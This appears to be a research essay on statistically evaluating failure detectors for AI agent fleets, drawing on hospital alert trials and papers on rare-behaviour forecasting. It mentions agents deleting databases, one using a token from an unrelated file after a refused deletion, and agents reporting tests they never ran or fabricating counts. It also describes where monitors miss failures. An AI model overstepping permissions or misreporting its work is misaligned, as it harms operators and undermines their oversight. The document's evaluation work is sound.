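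The equivalent for agents is a *silent trial*, in which the detector monitors live runs and records alarms that nobody acts on. If the developer enters one frozen detector, its AUROC on 12 new incidents has to exceed only 0.64 to be significant, instead of the 0.77 required for the best of 100 detectors. Several detectors can be tested on the same runs, and with three the Bonferroni threshold is 0.68.

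The fleet had 12 incidents in 100 days, or 0.12 a day. If they occur independently at that rate, the next 12 will take 12/0.12 = 100 days on average, with a standard deviation of √12/0.12, or 29 days. In 95% of cases the wait will be between 52 and 164 days.

That range assumes a true rate of 0.12 incidents a day, an estimate based on only 12 incidents. Including the uncertainty in the rate widens the range to about 44 to 227 days. A 100-day trial has only about an even chance of collecting 12 incidents, and a 90% chance requires about 170 days.

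If the company replaces the agents' language model 60 days into the trial, only about seven incidents will have occurred under the old version. The operator should decide before the trial begins whether a new version restarts the count, because anyone who decides afterwards will already know which choice makes the detector look better.

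## Missing labels, and alarms that change what happens

A silent trial produces a list of alarms, but someone still has to find out which runs failed. Some failures are obvious, such as a deleted database. Others are found only if someone reads the log, such as when an agent says a program passed tests that the agent never ran. Reviewers usually read the runs that the detector flagged, so they miss failures in the other runs and recall looks better than it is.

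### Failures nobody looked for

If the fleet's operator reviews only the 516 flagged runs, they find 16 failures. Recall appears to be 100%, because every failure they found had an alarm. The four missed failures are among the 49,484 runs that nobody opened. Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. It arises when a case's chance of being labelled depends on the result of the test being evaluated. Precision is still correct, because the operator checked every alarm.

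The operator can address this by also reviewing some unflagged runs, but a small sample establishes little. If the operator reviews 500 of them at random and finds no failures, the rule of three says that up to 0.6% of the unflagged runs, or about 297, could still be failures. Recall could therefore be as low as 5% (16 of 313). Showing that recall is at least 50% would take about 8,000 reviews that find no failures, or 1,300 hours at ten minutes each. If the alarm had missed four failures, a sample of that size would have about an even chance of containing at least one.

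The operator can get more out of 500 reviews by choosing high-scoring runs more often, provided each run has a known chance of selection. Each failure found then counts as one divided by that chance. For example, the operator could spend 250 reviews on the 2,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores and 250 on the other 47,484. A failure found in the high-scoring group would count as eight, and one found in the other group as 190. The estimated number of missed failures is right on average wherever they are, but its spread depends on how well the scores sort them:

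| Where the four missed failures are | Standard deviation, random sample | Standard deviation, sample by score |
|---|---|---|
| All among the 2,000 highest scores | 20 | 5 |
| Three there, one elsewhere | 20 | 14 |
| All elsewhere | 20 | 27 |

If this sample contains no failures, the upper bound rises from 297 to about 570, because the missed failures could all be in the group that got fewer reviews per run. The bound falls only if the operator assumes that the lower-scoring runs fail less often than the 2,000. If they fail at most a tenth as often, at most about 74 failures were missed and recall is at least 18%. If they fail at most a hundredth as often, at most about 29 were missed and recall is at least 35%. Relying on the detector's own scores is risky, because a new kind of failure that the detector does not recognise would get low scores and break the assumption.

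Flagged cases can lack labels too. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which raised 31,591 sepsis alerts at five hospitals. Staff evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Precision is 34% if none of the unevaluated alerts were correct and 45% if all of them were. Such a range is useful when few labels are missing, but for the fleet's recall, with no unflagged runs reviewed, it would be 0.03% to 100%.

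### Wrong labels

Reviewing every run would remove verification bias, but reviewers make mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly marks 0.1% of good runs as failures adds about 50 false failures to the fleet's 20 real ones. The detector flags 80% of the real failures but only about 1% of the false ones, so its measured recall is 24%. The reviewer could misjudge at most one good run in 25,000 without adding more than two false failures. Missing real failures does less harm. A reviewer who misses 10% of them removes two from the count, and measured recall stays about right unless the detector tends to miss the same failures.

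The effect reverses if reviewers can see the alarms and expect to find something wrong. If all 50 runs wrongly labelled as failures were flagged runs, measured recall would be 94% instead of the true 80%, and measured precision would be 13% instead of 3%. The staff who evaluated TREWS alerts were also responding to them, so the same expectation may have influenced their judgments.

Wrong labels do even more damage in an audit sample, because each failure in the random sample of 500 unflagged runs counts as about 99 failures. At an error rate of 0.1%, there is a 39% chance that the reviewer mislabels at least one of the 500 runs.

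Model judges are too inaccurate to label rare failures on their own. At the error rates Dubey measured (55% of failures caught, 5% of healthy cases flagged), a judge would flag 11 of the fleet's 20 real failures and about 2,500 good runs. Having people review only the flagged runs would introduce verification bias again, this time from the judge instead of the detector, because the reviewers would never see the nine failures the judge missed.

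A better safeguard is *blind double review*. Two people label each run without seeing the detector's score or each other's answer, and a third settles disagreements. They should also review some unflagged runs, so that they can't assume the detector flagged every run they are given. If each reviewer wrongly marks 0.1% of good runs as failures and their mistakes are independent, there is about a 5% chance that both will mark the same good run as a failure anywhere in the whole fleet. The third reviewer would have about 100 false marks to settle. If both reviewers tend to misjudge the same runs, double review helps much less. Reading the whole fleet twice would take 16,700 hours, but reading the flagged runs and a sample of 500 others twice would take about 340.

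### When someone acts on the alarm

Once people respond to alarms, even perfect labelling of what happened gives misleading results, because a prevented failure looks exactly like a false alarm. If the operator prevents 12 of the fleet's 16 flagged failures, eight failures remain, four of them flagged. Measured recall drops from 80% to 50%, and precision from 3.1% to 0.8%. If the operator prevents all 16, both drop to zero. Retraining the detector on these outcomes would train it to treat the warning signs as harmless.

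An intervention can also make an agent fail when it was about to succeed, so that a false alarm looks like a correct prediction.

Stopping an agent sometimes leaves evidence of the failure that was prevented. If a person refuses an agent's request to delete a database, the log still contains the request. An early alarm usually leaves no such evidence, because someone corrects the agent before it attempts anything harmful.

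A silent trial avoids the problem, but it measures only prediction, not whether a response would help. The operator also has to let failures happen, which is hard to justify when they could destroy data.

*Randomised alarms* measure both the precision of the alarms and the effect of responding to them. The system shows some alarms and withholds others at random. If the operator withholds half of the fleet's 516 alarms, about eight failures should follow the withheld ones, which gives an estimate of precision. Comparing these with the failures that follow visible alarms gives an estimate of the response's effect. But if responding prevents half of the failures, the operator needs about 3,000 alarms, or 19 months, for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Responding to a visible alarm can also prevent failures in runs whose alarms were withheld, for example when an engineer renews an expired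 password. Randomising by team or by week reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

A *counterfactual estimate* is an estimate of what would have happened to the same run if nobody had intervened. Medical researchers have to infer this from similar patients, but an agent's developer can copy the run at the moment of the alarm and let several copies continue in a sandbox. If three of ten copies fail, the alarm had about a 30% chance of being right. This works only if the sandbox reproduces everything the agent depends on, including websites and people's replies.

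### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have tried most of these designs. The main TREWS study was observational. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had identified before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1). Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, caution that this does not prove the alert saved lives, because nobody randomised the clinicians' responses. A well-staffed ward might respond faster and also provide better care. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study is about quick responses and does not show whether having the system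 helps.

Kaiser Permanente Northern California introduced its deterioration alert at 19 hospitals one after another, which allowed a stronger comparison. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a model that recalculated each patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours every hour. When that risk reached 8%, a nurse working remotely read the chart and contacted the hospital's rapid-response nurse. For hospitals without the system, Escobar ran the model on past records to find patients who would have triggered an alert, which gave a comparison group much like one with withheld alarms.

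Patients died within 30 days of the alert in 15.8% of the 15,487 cases with a response and 20.4% of the 28,462 without one. After adjustment for illness and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with a response (95% interval 10% to 22%). Among patients who never reached the threshold, mortality changed by only 3%, which chance could explain, so a general improvement in the hospitals is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the order of introduction was random for only the first three hospitals, and the study found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower mortality. Escobar therefore could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture.

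Simple before-and-after studies provide weaker evidence. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% with a deterioration alert, but anything else that changed over the same period could have contributed to the drop.

Three trials randomised whether staff received alerts. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a score based on how nurses document their patients, since worried nurses tend to record more. Staff saw the score in 37 hospital units but not in 37 others. The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, summarised in Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, ran a simple sepsis rule silently on every ward and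 made its alerts visible to one group of wards after another, in random order. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* randomised, patient by patient, whether staff were paged when sepsis treatment was at risk of falling behind schedule.

| Trial | Patients or admissions | Deaths with alerts | Deaths without alerts | Adjusted result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | 60,893 | 0.55% | 0.95% | Hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
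| SCREEN | 60,055 | 3.2% | 3.1% | Relative risk 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Treatment pages | 1,377 | 8.4% | 8.3% | Not given |

The CONCERN result, which looks the strongest, depends on how the trial counted deaths. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, which could be death, cardiac arrest, sepsis or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. A patient who was transferred and then died counted as a transfer, not a death. Unplanned transfers were 25% more common with the score, so some of the deaths missing from the score group's count may have occurred after a transfer.

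Those transfers also show how an alert can change the labels used to judge it. Rossetti and colleagues counted transfers to intensive care as deterioration when they built the model, so if a high score prompts a doctor to move a patient there, the prediction counts as correct even if the move prevents a death.

In SCREEN, the benefit appears only after adjustment for time and differences between wards. That adjustment is necessary because the visible alerts came later in the trial and COVID-19 changed the mix of patients. But the raw death rates were almost identical, so the conclusion depends heavily on the statistical model. *C. difficile* infections and emergency calls for cardiac arrest were both more common with visible alerts, even after adjustment.

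The treatment pages raised the share of patients who received all the recommended care from 17.1% to 22.7%. Mortality hardly differed, but the trial was too small to exclude a change of nearly three percentage points in either direction. Larger randomised trials can settle such questions. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of 15,965 patients in which physicians received warnings about those at high risk. The trial met its primary outcome.

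Together, these studies make it likely that alerts can save lives when trained staff respond to them. Escobar cites another hospital alert that front-line nurses largely ignored, and that alert changed neither mortality nor intensive care admissions.

### Accurate predictions, worse agents

Correcting an agent during a run can do more harm than leaving it alone, as restarting flagged runs did. In February 2026, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a *critic*, a small language model that estimates after each action how likely the run is to fail. On tasks kept out of its training, its AUROC was 0.94. When the estimated risk exceeded 60%, the software either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. The researchers tried each response with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities, which made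 four versions. The table shows each agent's success rate alone and with the best of the four:

| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent would have answered correctly straight away. Asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, one agent had the right answer at once. The critic's intervention led it to search instead, which triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotpotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

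Vasudev and colleagues express the trade-off with three rates. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

Intervention helps if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). The paper recommends estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. In its ALFWorld pilot, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so intervention would help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% failed, and intervention raised the success rate.

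Within a single pilot, though, the condition just means that more runs were rescued than spoiled. The reported percentages are consistent with 16 rescued and 9 spoiled out of 150 runs, a difference with a p-value of 0.23 on the exact McNemar test. The full test on 202 tasks found a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen, with a p-value of 0.014. If that p-value is uncorrected, it is just above the Holm threshold of 0.0125 for the best of four versions. The evidence for the large losses is much stronger than for the small gains.

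A pilot also needs to allow for ordinary variation between runs. In one test of Qwen on 100 HotpotQA questions, 11 successes became failures with intervention and seven failures became successes. But choosing the better of two completed runs would raise Qwen's success rate from 57% to 68%, so about 11 questions in 100 change from failure to success on a second attempt even without intervention. Running the agent twice without intervention would show how many changes to expect by chance.

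The critic's alarms were often wrong at the threshold used, although the study's title says that accurate prediction does not imply effective prevention. In the same test, Qwen solved 58 of the 100 questions alone, but 78 runs had at least three interventions. At least 36 of the 58 questions that Qwen could solve therefore triggered repeated alarms, a false-positive rate of 62% or more. The AUROC of 0.94 did not reveal these false alarms because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. If perfect predictions had limited interventions to runs that would otherwise fail, the success rate on HotpotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Better alarms would therefore have removed the harm, but the gain would still have been modest because these simple interventions rescued few runs.

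Rare failures make the trade-off harder. Suppose intervening in the fleet's flagged runs rescues half of the 16 failures and spoils 5% of the 500 successes. That prevents eight failures and causes 25, so the success rate falls. However, the formula counts all failures as equally bad. If the eight are deleted databases and the 25 are reports that someone has to request again, the operator should still intervene. Intervening is worthwhile when a prevented failure is more than about three times as bad as a spoiled run.

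### A new model version

The same critic left GLM's success rate on HotpotQA unchanged but cut MiniMax's by at least 25 points. A company that replaces its agents' model could therefore make a harmless intervention harmful without changing the detector.

A new version can also change the base rate. If it halves the fleet's failures while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision falls from 3.1% to 1.6% even though the agents have improved.

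A rise in false alarms is much easier to notice than a change in the incident rate or a fall in recall. The fleet produces about five alarms a day, so a doubling of false alarms would be clear within a week. Incidents come about once every eight days, so even if the new version never failed, it would take 25 days for the lack of incidents to be significant at the 5% level. A fall in recall could go unnoticed even longer, because missed failures produce no alarms and may never be reviewed.

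The old incidents may no longer be relevant either. Suppose seven of the fleet's 12 incidents occurred because the old model misread instructions, and five because of expired passwords and broken tools. If the new model no longer misreads those instructions, only the other five incidents are much use for predicting its failures. Even if the detector caught all five, the 95% interval for recall would run from 48% to 100%.

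The operator can check which old incidents are still relevant by restarting the new version of the agent several times from a point shortly before each failure. If the new agent never repeats a failure, that incident is weak evidence about how well the detector will work now. These replays cannot reveal mistakes that only the new version makes, so to test the detector on those, the operator has to wait for them to happen or find a substitute.

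## Near misses, planted failures and other substitutes

The fleet's operator needs about 100 days to collect another 12 incidents. At 500 runs a day, a failure that occurs once in a million runs would happen about every five and a half years, and collecting 12 would take 66 years. Developers therefore look for events that resemble real failures but are easier to collect. Each kind of substitute depends on a different assumption about how it resembles real failures.

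### Milder events in larger numbers

Medical researchers often combine a rare outcome with more common ones in a *composite outcome*. In the CONCERN trial of a hospital warning score, recorded deaths fell while transfers to intensive care rose, a difference that a single figure for all serious events would have hidden.

Testing a detector on a composite outcome can mislead in the same way. Suppose the fleet's permission system also blocked 120 attempts to delete data, and the detector flagged 108 of these but only three of the 12 incidents. Its composite recall is 111 of 132, or 84%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 90%. The interval is narrow, but the estimate mostly describes blocked attempts, and recall for incidents alone is only 25%.

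How well a near miss can replace an incident depends on what prevented the damage. If the PocketOS agent had happened to delete an empty volume, nobody would have lost anything. The steps leading up to the deletion would have been much the same, though, so the run would test a detector almost as well as the real deletion would. A deletion attempt that fails for lack of permission is a weaker test. The PocketOS agent went on to use a token from an unrelated file, and a run that ends at the refusal doesn't include that step.

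### From small earthquakes to large ones

Mild events can also be used to estimate how often severe ones happen. Seismologists do this with the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*

*N* is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more, and *a* depends on how active the region is. The slope *b* is usually close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude.

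Suppose a region has had 500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in ten years. If *b* is 1, it should average one of magnitude 7 or more every 20 years, even if the record contains none.

The standard error of *b* is about *b*/√*n* for *n* independent earthquakes. With 500 earthquakes, the 95% interval for *b* runs from 0.91 to 1.09, which gives an average wait of 11 to 37 years for a magnitude 7 earthquake. With the same yearly rate but only 50 earthquakes on record, the range would be 3 to 136 years. Aftershocks are not independent earthquakes, so counting them makes both ranges too narrow.

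Failing to record small events causes a different error. If the region's instruments missed half of the earthquakes between magnitudes 4 and 5, the record would show 275 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more and 50 of magnitude 5 or more, a 5.5-fold drop instead of a tenfold one. Extrapolating from that drop would predict a magnitude 7 earthquake every six years instead of every 20.

The line may also not hold for the largest earthquakes. Faults have a limited length, so the line must end at some magnitude. But some seismologists think that certain faults, including the one at Parkfield, produce earthquakes of a typical size more often than would be expected from their small earthquakes.

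Agent failures have no established law of this kind. Staff probably report few harmless mistakes, so the record of mild failures would be incomplete too. The most severe failures may also require something that mild ones don't, such as permission to delete backups. Extrapolating from agents without that permission is a poor way to predict failures in agents that have it.

### Failures planted on purpose

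Developers can produce failures by inserting errors into runs that would have succeeded. *AgenTracer* (2025) introduced an automated way to generate failed runs with the faulty step already marked, and Zhang and colleagues built on it. They replaced one step of a successful run with a faulty one, let the run continue, and discarded it if the agents recovered. They drew the faults from a list of four kinds for maths, such as a calculation error, and three for coding.

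Their results differ between the domains with many planted failures and the one with mostly natural failures. The Exact-F1 score below measures how well a detector identifies the exact step at fault, and a perfect score is 100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a general-purpose model that they did not train on their collection.

| Domain | Planted failures in the collection | Exact-F1, trained detector | Exact-F1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
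|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 247 of 247 | 78.9 | 49.3 |
| Maths | 333 of 397 | 77.4 | 50.3 |
| Research and tool use | At most 148 of 470 | 48.7 | 41.8 |

The third domain seems to be harder for any model, since DeepSeek scores about 8 points lower there than on the other two. But the trained detector scores about 29 points lower, as one would expect if it had partly learned the list of planted faults, although the domains differ in other ways.

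Zhang and colleagues also tested the detector on Who&When, an outside collection of natural failures. They report that it identified the right step 57.7% of the time, compared with 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These percentages correspond to 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 43, so they seem to have scored each detector only on the runs where it flagged a failure. If both detectors were given the same 43 runs, they identified the right step about equally often.

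Recall also depends on the kind of failure planted. When Dubey planted several kinds in live runs, his main monitor caught 48% to 100% of the agents stuck in loops, depending on the collection, but at most 20% of the cases where a tool returned the wrong document. Suppose a detector catches 90% of loops and 10% of wrong documents. If four-fifths of the planted failures are loops and the rest are wrong documents, its recall is 74%. With the proportions reversed, it is 26%. Because the developer chooses this mix, overall recall on planted failures is a poor guide to recall on real failures unless the two mixes match.

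Dubey also collected 30 runs without planting failures, and 11 failed. Seven agents stopped without answering, three made up a count, and one gave an answer that its sources didn't support. His monitors' AUROC on these failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing. This may be partly because he made the agents' output more random than in the calibration runs. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven silent stops. He had not planted any failures of that kind, so his planted tests could not have shown that the monitors missed them.

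Provoking an agent into failing seems more realistic than inserting an error, but provoked failures can still be easier to detect than natural ones. Dubey wrote simple checks that recalculate an agent's total from the data it received and confirm that it made the required tool calls. They caught all 26 fabrications he provoked, but only four of eight natural hallucinations in later runs. If both kinds were equally easy to catch, the chance of all four misses falling among the natural ones would be only about 0.15%.

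### Forecasting from queries that almost fail

Researchers can also estimate the rate of a failure that they have not yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's responses vary. A query that gets a safe answer today may get a harmful one in one of every 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, *p*, and convert it into a score:

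ψ = −log(−log *p*)

They then take the ten highest scores in a test set and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. As with the Gutenberg–Richter law, extending the line forecasts events too rare to appear in the data.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight line means it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) for the worst in 100,000.

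Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers.

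The forecast assumes that the line stays straight and that the test queries come from the same population as those in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows why the second assumption is fragile. If one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will include about 100. If these dangerous prompts are of a different kind from the rest, the line does not account for them.

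They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line, which would help only a developer able to retrain the agent's model.

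Measuring a low elicitation probability takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, that answer counts as one-hundredth of an answer. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

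In their estimates, rewording a request without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast depends heavily on the exact queries. They found that estimates from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. But the requests were 25 versions each of 309 originals, split at random, so nearly every original had versions in both groups. The result is therefore weak evidence that such estimates would predict the worst case among new requests.

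In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. For example, they keep the worst 10% of a set of prompts, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. If 40% of the prompts cause the failure after three such stages, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. The prompts are word sequences chosen by a mathematical formula, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment.

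Realistic inputs solve that problem but make failures scarce again. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) takes the openings of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and has the new model write the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation correctly predicted 92% of error trends. But if a behaviour occurs once in a million responses, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 replayed conversations will contain no examples of it.

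All of these methods estimate how often a model fails, but none measures a detector's recall. A developer could run the detector on the failures that the altered model produces, but would have to show that the alteration doesn't make those failures easier to detect.

### Learning only from success

In *one-class training*, a detector learns what successful runs look like and flags anything unusual, so it needs no failures for training. This assumes that failures look unusual and that successful runs in deployment look like those in training.

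Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained such a system on about 80 successful runs to find the faulty steps in failed ones. The system summarises the activations at each step as 64 numbers and learns the path these numbers usually follow. A step gets a higher score the further it is from the expected path.

Yeh and colleagues trained their method without failures but still needed 272 failed runs to validate it. They marked the faulty steps in 88 runs by hand and took the other 184 from Who&When. The method's AUROC for telling faulty steps from sound ones was 0.629 on the first set and 0.758 on the second. A standard outlier-detection method scored 0.589 on the first set, so the new method's extra complexity added little there.

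The researchers also used the failures to guide the design. One component raised the AUROC on Who&When by 0.172 but slightly worsened results on the first set. Without marked failures, they could not have known that it was worth including.

The system finds faults in runs already known to have failed, and its results are weak evidence about early warning. It rescales every run by its final length, which is unknown while the run is in progress. Its threshold also allows it to flag 20% of the steps in successful runs. If those flags were independent, about 80% of successful runs of average length (seven steps) would have at least one. Yeh and colleagues tested only failed runs, so they did not measure the actual share of successful runs that would be flagged.

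Dubey tested a case where the second assumption fails. He calibrated his main monitor on successful runs by one language model and used it on runs by another. Its AUROC was 0.527, and it raised false alarms in 75% of the successful runs. After he recalibrated it on the new model, its AUROC was 0.885. One-class training therefore requires new successful runs whenever the agent's model changes, but a busy fleet can produce those in a day.

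### Checking a substitute against a dozen incidents

Developers can check any substitute by holding back the real incidents and testing whether performance on the substitute predicts performance on them. If they also use those incidents to design the substitute, the two results may agree without being evidence about the next incident.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of a large set of planted failures. If its recall on real incidents were also 90%, it would catch eight or fewer of 12 only 2.6% of the time, so a result that low is good evidence that the planted failures are too easy. The check often misses a moderate difference, however:

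| True recall on real incidents | Chance of catching eight or fewer of 12 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 21% |
| 70% | 51% |
| 50% | 93% |

A dozen incidents can therefore show that a substitute is very poor. They would almost certainly have revealed a drop like the combined hijacking detector's, from 77% recall to 22.5% on a second benchmark. But a detector that catches 10 of the 12 could still have a true recall well below 90%.

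A developer may only want to know whether the substitute ranks detectors correctly. Suppose ten detectors have true recalls that average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Measuring each on 12 incidents adds a standard error of about 11.5 points. Even if the substitute gave every detector's true recall exactly, its correlation with the measured recalls would average only about 0.66, and with ten detectors it could easily fall anywhere between 0.04 and 0.91. Chance may therefore explain a strong correlation, and a weak one is poor evidence against the substitute.

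### When waiting is not an option

Despite these weaknesses, a substitute may be the only test available, because an operator can't responsibly wait for 12 destroyed databases, or for 12 failures that could each ruin the company. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test, so operators should plant failures only in a sandbox where the agent can't reach anything real.

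The developer knows which runs contain a planted failure and where it is, so nobody has to search thousands of unflagged runs for missed failures, as they would with real ones. A planted failure can also test the whole response, including whether the alarm reaches someone in time to stop the agent.

A bad result on a substitute is often more informative than a good one. If a detector misses half of the planted database deletions in a sandbox that closely matches the real system, the operator has little reason to trust it with a real database. If it catches all of them, the operator knows only that it can recognise those particular deletions, so they still need backups the agent can't reach.
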